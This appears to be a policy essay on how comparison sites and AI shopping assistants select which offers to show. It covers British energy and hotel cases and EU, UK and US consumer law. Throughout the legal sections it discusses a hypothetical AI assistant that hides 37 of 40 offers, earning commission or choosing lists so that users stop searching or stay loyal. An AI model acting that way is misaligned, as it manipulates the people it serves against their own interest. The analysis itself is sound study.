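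A few days after Ofgem's decision, a parliamentary committee questioned the heads of five comparison sites. The Energy and Climate Change Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) records the chair asking MoneySuperMarket's chief executive, Peter Plumb, whether the site left out the best deals because it earned commission on others. "No. That is one of the reasons," Plumb replied. He added that suppliers also kept some tariffs off the site, either because they did not want so many new customers or because they did not want existing customers to see better deals.

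Compare the Market's managing director, Paul Galligan, told the committee that when the site by default showed only the tariffs people could switch to through it, about 600 users a day asked to see the whole market. After it began to show the whole market first, he said, more than 8,000 a day narrowed the results. Galligan concluded that people wanted the shorter list.

But Galligan did not give the total number of users. If the site had 50,000 a day, for example, about 1% asked for more tariffs under the old default and 16% asked for fewer under the new one. Most people would then have kept the default list both times. Those who narrowed the list may also have wanted an easy switch without realizing that they could miss a cheaper tariff.

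Later that month the MPs called for compensation in *Price comparison sites should pay compensation to misled energy consumers* (2015). They found that some sites had used misleading language to get people to choose a view that showed only tariffs that earned the site commission, and that others had hidden the other tariffs behind several drop-down menus. They wanted sites to show all deals by default, and asked Ofgem to consider making sites disclose the commission on each switch. This was a political judgment, not a court's finding that the sites had broken the law.

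Few people seem to have worried about missing suppliers. *Price comparison websites*, a 2015 CMA working paper, describes a survey that asked people why they were not confident of getting the right deal from a comparison site. Only 13% mentioned that the sites did not include every supplier's prices. This fits Enke's finding that people often don't think about information they can't see, although some may have known that suppliers were missing and not minded.

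### Why Britain stopped requiring the whole market

In June 2016, the CMA recommended that Ofgem drop the requirement to show the whole market and instead make sites say how much of the market they covered. Ofgem's *Confidence Code Review 2016* (2017) sets out the reasoning. When a site paid for advertising, the users it attracted might switch directly to a supplier that paid the site nothing, which gave the site less reason to advertise. The CMA expected that without the requirement, sites would advertise more and make their services easier to use, so more people would look for a better tariff.

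The CMA also wanted sites to negotiate exclusive deals with suppliers, and it was about to remove a rule that limited each supplier to four tariffs. Without that limit, a supplier could release many tariffs at similar prices to push its competitors down the page, and a site that had to list every tariff could do little about it. The CMA was worried about the effect on competitors, but such a list could also affect buyers' beliefs if, as Hajaj and colleagues suspected, closely packed prices convince people that lower ones are rare.

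Another reason was that the requirement could itself mislead people. *Changes to price comparison websites will undermine trust and competition* (2016), by the Energy and Climate Change Committee, quotes the CMA's warning that customers might believe they were seeing the whole market when they weren't. The requirement had exceptions, including one for tariffs that a supplier had asked sites to remove. Yet Ofgem's notice about the 2015 rules had assured people that accredited sites listed every available tariff.

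The committee nevertheless opposed the change, arguing that it would undermine trust and put smaller suppliers at a disadvantage. Utility Week reported that one of those suppliers, GB Energy Supply, called the change "completely illogical". The CMA replied that people could still use a comparison tool run by the charity Citizens Advice, which covered the market but did not arrange switches. The tool would help only people who knew about it and thought they needed a second opinion.

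Ofgem relaxed the requirement in two steps.

| From | What an accredited site could show first |
|---|---|
| Before the end of March 2015 | Only tariffs that paid it commission |
| End of March 2015 | Every available tariff, unless the user actively chose the shorter list |
| September 2017 | Only tariffs that paid it commission, if users could easily reach a wider list |
| July 2018 | Any selection, because the whole-market requirement had ended |

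As part of the 2017 change, Ofgem also required messages about market coverage and made sorting by price the default. It expected people to benefit from better services and exclusive deals. It acknowledged that people who had used the sites to find cheaper tariffs available elsewhere might pay more if they didn't notice the wider list. Ofgem judged that fewer people would lose than gain, but gave no figure for either group, so its assessment can't show whether the change saved people money overall.

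Partial coverage does not necessarily raise prices. In an experiment by García-Gallego and colleagues, people set prices and a computer simulated the buyers. Prices were lower when a platform listed a fixed group of sellers than when it listed a random selection. A seller that knows it will be listed has a stronger reason to compete for the platform's users. But the platform in the experiment charged no commission, and the dispute in Britain was about commissions.

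### Comparison tools and hotel bookings in Britain

The CMA extended its preference for transparency to other markets in its 2017 study of digital comparison tools. In the final report that September, it asked sites to be clear about how they make money, how many deals they display and how they order the results. It did not ask them to cover the whole market. These were general principles for comparison sites, not a finding that particular sites had broken the law.

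The following month, the CMA opened an investigation of hotel booking sites under consumer law. It was concerned that sites did not tell people when commission affected the order of results, exaggerated discounts, and used misleading messages about popularity and availability to hurry people into booking. Some sites also placed sold-out hotels among the results to put pressure on users. This tactic could influence people's beliefs about the market by showing them options they couldn't choose, whereas the comparison site in the original study did so by leaving options out.

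In February 2019, Expedia, Booking.com, Agoda, Hotels.com, ebookers and Trivago agreed to change these practices, including by telling users when commission had affected the ranking and no longer placing sold-out hotels in the results to create pressure. Because the companies agreed voluntarily, no court decided whether the practices were unlawful, and the CMA imposed no fines. As in Australia, the remedy changed what the sites told people, but the sites could still choose which hotels to list.

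### Airline reservation systems

American regulators went further with the computer systems that travel agents used to find and book flights. In the early 1980s, airlines owned the main systems, including American's Sabre and United's Apollo, and listed their own flights ahead of competitors' flights that suited the traveller as well or better. Agents booked most flights from the first screen. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building Sabre.

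In 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, barred airline-owned reservation systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights in their main displays and required them to apply the same ranking criteria to every participating airline. The board acted because the owners were using the displays to take bookings from competitors and could mislead travellers, who relied on what their travel agents saw. The rule made biased ranking unlawful even if the owner had made no false claim and had told agents about the bias.

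The Department of Transportation, which had taken over the rules, let most of them expire in January 2004 and let the ban on biased displays expire that July. By then, US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, so the owners no longer had flights of their own to favour. Travellers could also compare and book flights online, so airlines could reach them without the systems.

When airlines sold their reservation systems, one motive for bias disappeared, but others remained. American had once owned Sabre and benefited from displays that favored its flights. In January 2011, during a dispute with American over how the airline distributed its fares, Sabre made American's flights harder for travel agents to find.

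## What does current law require of an AI assistant that shows a selection?

Suppose an AI shopping assistant finds 40 offers for a printer, shows three without mentioning the other 37, and earns a commission if the user buys. Everything it writes is true. As of December 2026, no general consumer law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States requires it to show all 40. In the EU it probably has to explain how it ranks offers, and under British guidance it should say how much of the market it searched. In the US, its obligations depend more on whether leaving out the other offers gives a false impression. Several of the clearest duties apply only when sellers pay the company that runs the assistant.

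### What a buyer needs to know

The EU has passed several laws on digital services since 2022, but the law firm Goodwin (2025) points out that older consumer law still governs matters such as price transparency and advertising standards. The most important of these older laws for AI shopping assistants is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under Article 7, a business misleads people if it leaves out information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision and the omission is likely to change that decision.

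An authority can apply Article 7 without showing that the business meant to mislead anyone or that a particular customer changed her mind, which makes it much easier to use than a rule that requires proof of intent. The hard part is deciding what the buyer needs to know. A shop, for example, doesn't have to tell its customers that a competitor is cheaper. The directive also allows for limited space. That is a good reason not to list 37 printers in a chat window, but it hardly justifies leaving out a sentence saying that they exist.

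In the printer example, leaving out the $380 offer changed the buyer's decision, but a court might hesitate to say that she needed to know about an offer she would never have chosen. No court seems to have considered the argument that she did.

In 2017, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a situation fairly close to the forty-offer case. It held that users of a website comparing funeral prices needed to know that the site included only undertakers who had agreed to pay it a commission. An assistant that drops offers because the sellers pay nothing would therefore probably have to say so, at least in Germany. The ruling is less relevant if all forty sellers pay the same commission, because then the commission doesn't explain why 37 of them are missing.

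A company might also argue that the average consumer knows three printers aren't the whole market, since the law assumes this consumer is reasonably well informed and observant. But in a 2024 case about an Italian lender, Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. Enke's finding that many people ignore missing numbers even when they know the selection rule would be useful evidence against this argument.

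The directive also covers true statements that mislead through their overall presentation. Among the practices it bans outright, one is close to the belief effect: a business may not give materially inaccurate information about market conditions, or about the possibility of finding the product, in order to sell on worse terms than the market normally offers. The assistant in our case has given only accurate information, so this ban would apply only if a court treated the impression left by three true prices as inaccurate information about the market.

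### Ranking and commissions

Since May 2022, the directive has had a specific rule for services that let people search for products from different sellers. They must explain the main parameters that determine the ranking and how much weight each carries, on a page that users can easily reach from the results. The rule applies wherever the sale takes place. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, considers it likely to cover recommendations by AI agents because its wording doesn't depend on the technology. He expects the same of a similar rule for online marketplaces in the Consumer Rights Directive. (Busch's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.)

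The rule exempts online search engines, and the provider of an assistant that searches the whole web could claim that exemption. The rule also concerns the *relative prominence* of products. An offer that never appears has no prominence, so one could argue either that leaving it out is the most extreme form of ranking or that it isn't ranking. A company could comply by publishing the statement "we consider price, reviews and delivery time, in that order", and the user would still not know that the assistant had found 37 more offers.

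If the commission affects which offers come first, the company has to list it among the main parameters. The directive also bans search results that don't clearly disclose advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher place. Such a payment can be a higher commission, according to the 2019 directive that introduced the ban. So the ban doesn't apply if every seller pays 5% and the commission doesn't affect the assistant's choice, but if a seller can move up by paying 8%, the assistant must disclose this in the results.

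### Stricter rules for electricity, bank accounts and insurance

For a few products, EU law also regulates how much of the market comparison tools must cover. Each member state must ensure that at least one free comparison tool covers the entire market for household electricity. Other tools that serve this purpose must include as many offers as practicable and, before displaying results, state that their coverage is incomplete. Officially recognized comparison sites for bank accounts must cover a significant part of the market and give the same kind of warning if they leave anything out.

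Under insurance law, an intermediary that tells customers its advice is based on a fair and personal analysis must have analysed a sufficiently large number of the policies on the market. An assistant that compares policies and lets users buy one could count as an insurance intermediary, depending on how the purchase works. But Busch notes that these laws assume a person reads standardized information and makes an informed choice at an identifiable moment, and it isn't clear how they apply when an AI system reads the information for that person.

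None of these rules applies to printers, but they show that European lawmakers think buyers need to know how much of the market a selection covers, at least when the product is essential or hard to compare.

### Platforms and gatekeepers

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. This second requirement could limit an assistant that adjusts its shortlists to how patient a user seems, but only for people who choose the version without profiling.

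It isn't clear whether these rules cover AI assistants. Busch explains that this depends on whether the assistant counts as an online platform, which the Act defines as a service that stores information at users' request and disseminates it to the public. An assistant built into a marketplace is part of such a platform, but a chatbot that writes a private answer for one person fits the definition poorly.

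The Act also bars platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. But this ban excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers, such as recommending printers to consumers for a commission, so it adds almost nothing in our case.

The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and only to the services named in the designation. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar products from other companies. Showing even a single result counts as ranking under the Act, so the rule still applies when a gatekeeper shows only a few options. The same article covers crawling and indexing, the earlier steps in which a service collects and stores what it can later display. The article can therefore apply to unfair treatment in how a gatekeeper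 assembles the candidate set, whereas most consumer law covers only what the user sees.

In our case, all forty offers come from other sellers, so the gatekeeper isn't favouring itself. Article 6(5) also requires fair and non-discriminatory conditions for ranking. A seller left out because it paid a lower commission could try to rely on that requirement. A seller left out because its high price would have made the buyer suspicious has a weaker complaint, since it probably wouldn't have made the sale anyway.

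Franck and Peitz conclude that the Act constrains how gatekeepers design recommendations but doesn't regulate the power to recommend itself. It protects certain user choices and sellers' access through rules on ranking, data and transparency, and a ban on circumventing them. A gatekeeper can comply with all these rules and still choose the three offers that most discourage a buyer from visiting a competitor.

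### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act seems directly relevant to assistants that show only some options. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since 2 August 2025 a company that breaks it has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

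The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break the ban even if it did not aim to distort behaviour, because it is enough that the technique does so.

Our assistant probably wouldn't cause enough harm to meet the ban's condition. Buyers' losses in the earlier cases were small, from a few cents in the seven-price example to roughly A$22 per affected Trivago booking. The Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, and harm to groups counts too, so an authority could try to add up small losses. But the preamble also states that common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. Busch describes the ban as comparatively vague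 and untested in this area. The ban applies more naturally to an assistant that talks a confused person into an expensive loan.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The proposal's explanatory memorandum states that it keeps the substance of the directive's rules on misleading omissions and its list of banned practices. The analysis above would therefore still largely apply.

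Article 10's general ban on deceptive design would be the biggest change for AI assistants that show a selection. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would prohibit any trader from designing or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles that of the Digital Services Act, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, so it would not matter whether a chatbot counts as a platform. The Commission could also add specific designs to a list of banned ones without the full legislative process.

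A design could violate this ban without making a false statement, and it would only need to be *likely* to distort behaviour. The ban might well cover a company that tested different shortlists and chose the ones that led the fewest people to go elsewhere. The company would reply that every shortlist influences what people do, and that choosing one is the service its users asked for. A court would need a way to distinguish distortion from ordinary selection, and Article 10 doesn't provide one for lists of products.

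Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out a smaller change in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. The proposal makes explicit that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind that the law on unfair practices protects. This would help in a case against an assistant that withholds offers to keep people asking it for more. The change isn't needed when a shortlist makes someone stop searching and buy, because a purchase already counts as a transactional decision.

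The proposal also rewords the test for vulnerable consumers to include people whose circumstances are serious enough to impair their judgment. A recent bereavement might qualify, but needing a printer by tonight probably wouldn't, even though an assistant could infer from it that the buyer won't look much further.

The proposal's effect on AI agents is less clear. Freshfields' *Navigating the EU's Digital Fairness Act* mentions new rules for AI agents that act for consumers, but doesn't describe them. Read literally, that phrase fits agents that make purchases better than assistants that leave the choice to the user. Sibony and colleagues, writing on the day of publication, left open whether the proposal protects people well when AI agents are involved.

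The proposed regulation would change enforcement more than the substance of the rules. National authorities currently enforce the directive through 27 sets of national law. The regulation would apply directly, and the Commission could investigate widespread infringements and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. But the proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not taken positions on it, and either may change the text. The regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force.

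### British guidance on deal comparison

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains Britain's rules on unfair commercial practices, which took effect in April 2025. Its rule on misleading omissions closely resembles the EU's because both are based on the 2005 directive. Britain did not adopt the EU's later rule on explaining rankings. The CMA can now decide that a company has broken consumer law without going to court, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

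The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026) includes an example very similar to our case. A business offers a deal comparison service in which an AI agent asks customers what they want, then finds and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA writes that the business should clearly and prominently disclose important information, such as how much of the market the agent looked at, what data it searched and any limitations in the results. The business should also be open about how it ranks results and about any links with suppliers.

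Our assistant discloses none of this, so it falls short of the guidance on coverage, ranking and commission. The guidance doesn't call for the assistant to show more offers or to say how many it found and left out. The phrase "limitations in the results" could include the 37 missing offers, but it could equally refer to shops that the agent couldn't search.

The guidance describes what the CMA thinks the 2024 Act requires, but it isn't law, and a court could disagree. The example also concerns a service that promises the *cheapest* deals, and an assistant that promises only some good options has made a weaker commitment. Still, a company that ignored such a specific example would struggle to claim that it didn't know what the regulator expected.

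The CMA states that a business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or provides the agent. The business must also avoid misleading customers through what the agent leaves out. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) concludes that the risk stays with the business, which should assess it in detail before using such a tool.

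The CMA published a research paper on AI agents at about the same time. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* lists, among the concerns in that paper, that people may delegate purchases in a way they can no longer easily scrutinize. This concern applies to a buyer who sees three offers and has no way of knowing about the rest, but neither the paper nor the guidance creates a separate duty to preserve her ability to check.

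### Half-truths and silence in American law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. The FTC can treat an omission as deceptive, for example when it creates a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because of what the speaker leaves out. Since 1984, the FTC has distinguished half-truths from pure silence, and it does not consider a company deceptive for saying nothing on a subject in circumstances that don't imply anything about it.

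"Here are three printers under $350" implies almost nothing about the rest of the market. "These are the best deals available" implies that the assistant compared the available deals, so it would be deceptive if the assistant had searched only shops that pay commission. A phrase such as "my top three picks" falls between these, and the FTC would need evidence of how users understand it.

The FTC could instead call the practice unfair, which requires no false impression. It would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can count as substantial. But the company would point out that anyone can open another website, and that short lists save people time. An experiment showing that users don't realize they should look further would help the FTC answer the first point. To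 answer the second, the FTC would need to compare the assistant's list with an equally short one chosen another way.

American law is clearer about commissions. The FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain how it applies the ban on deception, require endorsers to disclose any connection with the seller that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement, unless the audience would already expect that connection. FTC staff apply this to people who earn a commission when readers buy through their links. An AI assistant that earns a commission on products it recommends would probably be treated the same way, although the Guides were written mainly with human endorsers in mind. In 2020, the FTC settled a case against LendEDU, a website that presented its rankings of loan companies as objective while selling places in them.

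The FTC's staff have long applied the same idea to search. In 2013 they wrote to search companies, including shopping sites, that failing to distinguish advertising from ordinary results could be deceptive, and that this would hold whatever form search took in the future. In a May 2023 post, staff added that people should know if an AI product's answer steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. These letters and posts do not bind companies or courts.

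Each state also has its own consumer protection law, and some of these cover more omissions. New York's highest court held in 1995 that a business may break the state's ban on deceptive practices if it alone has material information relevant to the consumer and does not provide it. This rule fits our case well because only the assistant's operator knows which 37 offers the assistant left out. The buyer would still have to show that a reasonable consumer would be misled and that she was harmed.

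Newer state laws mostly address other features of AI and algorithms. California bars companies from using a bot that hides that it is artificial in order to deceive people into buying something. This doesn't affect an assistant that everyone knows is AI. Since November 2025, New York has required a notice when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price. An assistant that uses the same data to decide which prices the customer sees doesn't set a price, so it doesn't need the notice.

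No American authority seems to have brought a case about the offers an AI assistant leaves out. The FTC's AI cases have mainly been about exaggerated claims of what a product can do. State of AI's *Agentic Commerce Consumer Protection* (2026) reports that by April, federal regulators and the attorneys general of California and New York had issued no guidance specifically on AI agents making purchases the buyer didn't intend. The site doesn't name its author, and its claim is about buying agents, but it is consistent with the lack of cases.

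### Who can demand the records

Several authorities can ask for the candidate set. National consumer authorities in the EU can require a company to hand over any relevant documents or data when they investigate a suspected infringement, and can make test purchases under a false identity. Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can demand a gatekeeper's data, algorithms and information about its tests, which could include comparisons of how many users leave when shown different shortlists.

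The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms and search engines to explain how their recommender systems work if regulators ask. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for internal data from these services if their research concerns a systemic risk in the EU, such as a threat to consumer protection. A team that wanted to run the subset comparison on a large marketplace's assistant could argue that its study concerns such a threat.

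In Britain, the CMA can issue notices that require companies to provide information for a consumer investigation. The FTC can demand documents when it suspects a violation. It can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. In 2024, it used such orders to study companies that help sellers tailor prices to individuals. In January 2025, its staff described a hypothetical shopper who is identified as a new parent and shown more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of her results. The FTC could use the same power to ask assistant companies how they choose a shortlist.

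These powers cover only existing records, and no general consumer law described here requires an assistant's operator to save every offer the assistant found for a request.

### A truthful selection that nobody paid for

In another version of this example, the company earns its money from subscriptions and takes no commission or other payment from sellers. It chooses three of the forty offers because tests showed that users who see those three rarely try a rival assistant. Each offer is real, and the assistant makes no claim about the market.

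| Rule | Does it reach this case? |
|---|---|
| EU directive, misleading omissions | Possibly, if the average consumer needs to know about the missing offers |
| EU directive, explanation of ranking | Yes, unless the assistant is a search engine, but an explanation is all it requires |
| EU directive, undisclosed paid ranking | No |
| Digital Services Act | Only if the assistant is part of a platform or a very large search engine, and then mainly through transparency |
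| Digital Markets Act | No, unless a gatekeeper treats sellers unfairly or favours its own products |
| AI Act, manipulation | Very unlikely, because each buyer loses little |
| Digital Fairness Act, deceptive design (proposed) | Possibly, if the selection is likely to distort behaviour |
| UK 2024 Act, as the CMA interprets it | Probably, but a clear statement of coverage and ranking may be enough |
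| US ban on deceptive practices | Only if the silence implies something false |
| US ban on unfair practices | Possibly, if buyers could not reasonably have avoided the loss |
| US Endorsement Guides | No |

The rules on misleading omissions are the strongest of those already in force, but the provider of an assistant has a defence if sellers don't pay it. In 2013, the EU's Court of Justice held that the publisher of a free newspaper fell outside the directive when it ran sponsored articles about other companies' products without labelling them as advertisements. The provider of an assistant with no stake in the printers could argue that it, too, isn't promoting anything of its own. However, the rule on ranking expressly covers search services, wherever the purchase takes place. The assistant subscription is also a product, and subscribers could be misled about how thorough the service is.

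The directive's average-consumer test may also make a violation hard to prove. Hiding offers changes the decisions only of buyers whose search cost lies within a certain range, which was narrow in the seven-price example. If most buyers would have stopped searching anyway, or continued anyway, a court may find that the omission didn't affect the average consumer, even if the company gained thousands of sales from buyers within that range. An authority might have a stronger case if it showed that the assistant identifies those buyers and reserves its most discouraging lists for them, because the directive lets a court consider the average member of the group that a practice targets.

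Even a successful case might change little. The obvious remedy is a disclosure such as "I searched 200 shops, found forty offers and chose these three." That would answer the CMA's question about coverage and resolve most complaints about non-disclosure. But it could also convince the buyer that 200 shops are enough and make her even less likely to look at another.

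## Which rules would reduce the harm, and at what cost?

Of the cheap remedies, a coverage statement comes closest to correcting buyers' beliefs, but only if it reveals how expensive the hidden offers are. Labels on paid placements and published ranking criteria mainly address other problems. A duty of loyalty and audits address the company's reasons for choosing which options to show, but they cost more and are harder to enforce. Nobody seems to have tested how any of these rules changes the beliefs of buyers who use an AI assistant, so this comparison relies on models, older experiments and what happened with comparison sites.

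### Labels on paid products

A "Sponsored" label gives the buyer a reason to be wary of one product on the list, but no information about the offers she can't see. If the $110 offer in the seven-price example had a label, she would still see $100, $110 and $120, and another visit would still seem worth 44 cents. Labels are a weak remedy even for steering. Most people in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues still chose a sponsored book when they could see the labels.

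A company could also avoid labels by charging every seller the same commission and arguing that nobody has paid for better placement. But labels cost little and hardly interfere with useful curation, since the assistant can still choose which options to show.

### The price of offers nobody would buy

In the seven-price example, prices range from $100 to $160. A buyer who sees only the three cheapest offers may stop searching, though she would have kept looking if she had seen all seven. More information about cheap offers can't correct her estimate of how widely prices vary, because she already sees the cheapest ones. She needs to know about the expensive offers.

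The table compares several true statements that could accompany the three prices. As before, the buyer fits a normal curve to the prices and expects one new price from the next site.

| What the buyer learns | How she fills in the rest | Value of another visit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three prices | She takes them for a fair sample | $0.44 |
| "These are the cheapest of seven offers" | She estimates the most likely curve, given four higher prices | $0.30 |
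| "The offers I found cost $100 to $160" | She adds $160 to the three prices she can see | $1.94 |
| "I found seven offers, costing $100 to $160" | She spaces the other three evenly between $120 and $160 | $0.59 |
| All seven prices | Nothing is missing | $0.59 |

Giving only the number of offers makes the problem worse, because she becomes more confident that everything hidden is more expensive. (The other estimation method described earlier would instead give 85 cents, but few shoppers would use either method.) Giving only the range can make her search too much. She treats $160 as one price in four instead of one in seven, so a buyer with a search cost of $1 would look further for a saving worth 59 cents. With both the number and the range, she can work out roughly where the missing prices lie.

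The match is exact only because the prices in the example are evenly spaced. Whether the correction makes the buyer more or less willing to search depends on how she forms her beliefs. If she places a bell curve of fixed width over each price, both the full list and an accurate coverage statement make her less willing to search than the short list alone does. A regulator should therefore judge a coverage statement by whether people's estimates become more accurate, not by whether they search more.

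An assistant could get around the rule by ending its search as soon as it has three similar prices. It could then truthfully say, "I found three offers, costing $100 to $120." Requiring it to report how many shops it searched would expose this, but a large number may convince the buyer that no other shop is worth trying. Naming a few large shops that the assistant did not search would probably help the buyer more.

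Stating the price range of all the options an assistant found works best when the products are identical. If a buyer is told that the vacuum cleaners ranged from $60 to $900, she learns little about whether the shortlist leaves out one that would suit her apartment better. But the statement takes up only a line, and the assistant can still show just a few options.

### A link to the full list

A "show all offers" button lets buyers who want more than a summary see the hidden prices, but it is hard to get people to use it. On Trivago, nearly all clicks went to the highlighted offer.

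Buyers who open the full list won't necessarily search more. In experiments by Hajaj and colleagues, longer lists by themselves made people more likely to stop searching, up to about 30 prices. But even more people stopped when the Minimal method showed them only the cheapest prices than when they saw all 30. The button to open the full list should therefore lead some people to keep looking when the shortlist is of that kind.

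A company that has found 300 offers could exploit both findings by presenting the 30 cheapest as its full list, so that the page looks thorough and its prices are close together. A rule would therefore have to define which offers count, which is difficult when an assistant has skimmed dozens of web pages and extracted prices from only some of them. The button would barely inconvenience people who want a short answer, but making the long list the default would take away the main service they came for.

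### Objective criteria can still discourage a search

Some rules require companies to rank products fairly or to explain how they rank them. Under the UK CMA's Fair Ranking requirement, Google must rank unpaid search results, including those in AI Overviews, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It must also explain its rankings to businesses and warn them of significant changes.

A rule requiring objective, non-discriminatory criteria protects sellers from arbitrary treatment, but it would still allow an assistant to show only the three cheapest offers, which is the list that makes the buyer stop searching in the seven-price example. If the assistant had to publish that criterion, she would learn that the missing offers cost more, and by the calculation above, another visit would seem worth 30 cents to her instead of 44.

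Publishing criteria also lets buyers who understand them learn from the order of the products. Boleslavsky and colleagues model how a platform would exploit this.

### When buyers understand the order

The model has two products. B is familiar, while A is new and may not suit the buyer. The platform earns more on A and knows from its data whether A suits her. It chooses which product she sees first. She can buy that product at once, or incur a search cost to see the other and then choose between them.

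The following figures are made up but satisfy the model's conditions. B is worth $50 to every buyer, net of its price. A is worth $100 if it suits her and nothing if it doesn't. When she looks at A, reviews and other details have a 50% chance of revealing whether it suits her. One buyer in five is "captive", with a search cost so high that she always buys the first product. The others, the "searchers", can see the second product at a cost of $20.

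Let θ be the value of B and c the search cost, both as fractions of what A is worth when it suits her, and let r be the chance that the details settle the question. A searcher who sees A first and learns nothing from the details buys it if she thinks the chance that it suits her is at least

θ_A = θ − c,

which is 30% here, because going on to B would leave her with $50 − $20 = $30. If she sees B first, she goes on to look at A only if she thinks that chance is at least

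θ_B = (θ(1 − r) + c) / (1 − rθ),

which is 60%.

Suppose first that the algorithm is opaque, so buyers don't know how the platform chooses the order. If the platform secretly shows A first more often, buyers don't interpret the position any differently, so the platform has no reason to limit how often it does this. When buyers initially give A less than a 30% chance, the only possible outcome is that A always comes first and the order reveals nothing. When they give A a higher chance, there are also outcomes in which they distrust whatever comes first and the platform earns less. The platform would therefore benefit from a voluntary norm against personalizing the order, because buyers who believed in the norm would infer nothing from the position.

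If the algorithm is transparent, the platform can influence what buyers infer. Suppose A suits 24 buyers in 100, and the platform shows A first to all 24 of them and to 56 of the others. Anyone who sees A first can infer a 30% chance that it suits her (24 in 80), which is just high enough for a searcher who learns nothing more to buy it. The other 20 see B first, so they know that A doesn't suit them. A's sales almost double, but buyers benefit too, because those 20 get the better product without searching.

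The order can also harm buyers. Suppose A suits only 6 buyers in 100. The platform now shows B first to those 6 and to 4 others, and shows A first to the remaining 90, none of whom it suits. A searcher who sees B first infers a 60% chance that A suits her, so she looks at A too. A captive buyer can't look further, so she ends up with B if A would suit her, and usually with a useless A if it wouldn't.

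If buyers initially give A at least a 30% chance, the platform again shows A first to everyone, so transparency leads to the same outcome that the platform prefers under opacity. With these figures, the harmful ordering is more profitable when the chance is below 12%, and the helpful ordering is more profitable when the chance is between 12% and 30%.

### Why transparent recommendations can undo the gain

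The platform might also recommend products in words, separately from the order in which it shows them. When buyers understand how it chooses its recommendations, the platform no longer needs the order to convey information. It always shows A first and uses the recommendation to persuade buyers.

When A suits 24 buyers in 100, the platform recommends A to 80 of the 100 and B to the other 20, the same split it previously made through the order in which it showed the products. But the 20 who are now told that B is better still see A first. The searchers among them have to spend $20 to reach B, and the captives buy A anyway. The table shows the results for 100 buyers, with any search cost subtracted from the value of each purchase.

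| | Opaque order | Transparent order | Transparent recommendations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A suits 24 in 100** | | | |
| Sales of A | 29.6 | 57.6 | 61.6 |
| Average value to captives | $24 | $34 | $24 |
| Average value to searchers | $38.40 | $42.40 | $38.40 |
| **A suits 6 in 100** | | | |
| Sales of A | 22.4 | 24.4 | 30.4 |
| Average value to captives | $6 | $5 | $6 |
| Average value to searchers | $32.10 | $32.00 | $32.10 |

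Extending transparency to recommendations thus removes the whole gain in one case and the whole loss in the other. Even when A rarely suits people, searchers can gain from a transparent order. If product details settled the question only 40% of the time, the extra information from the order would be worth more to searchers, and they would gain 24 cents.

Boleslavsky and colleagues propose a rule they call recommendation-display consistency, which requires a platform to make the product it recommends easy to inspect and buy. An assistant could not write that B suits the user better while putting the purchase button under A. The rule preserves the gain in the upper half of the table but also brings back the loss in the lower half. A regulator would need to know how hopeful buyers are about the profitable product, which will vary from product to product.

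Transparency in the model also means that buyers understand what it implies about a product when the platform shows it first, which requires more than publishing a list of factors. A page about ranking in the terms of service is unlikely to achieve this, since Enke found that many people ignore missing information even when they know the selection rule. Every buyer in the model can also reach both products, so the results concern how a known selection is arranged and don't show whether published criteria would correct buyers' beliefs about offers that an assistant leaves out.

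### A duty to act in the user's interest

Lawmakers could require the company to act in the user's interest, instead of regulating what appears on the screen. Lawyers call someone with such a duty a fiduciary. Trustees are one example, and many countries impose similar duties on some financial advisers. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that the duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI. Under the version it describes, an assistant with a conflict of interest would have to disclose the conflict, eliminate it or decline to help.

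*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the duty on developers, who could not let their interest in engagement, retention or revenue drive design choices that primarily subordinate users' welfare. The duty would cover a company that has no paying sellers but picks three offers because users who see them rarely try a rival. Most current rules barely reach this case.

A loyal assistant could still show three printers. In the seven-price example, it would tell a buyer with a search cost of 50 cents that another site is worth checking, or check that site for her. It would tell a buyer with a search cost of $1 that she can stop searching. The duty therefore accounts for differences between buyers, which a standard notice does not.

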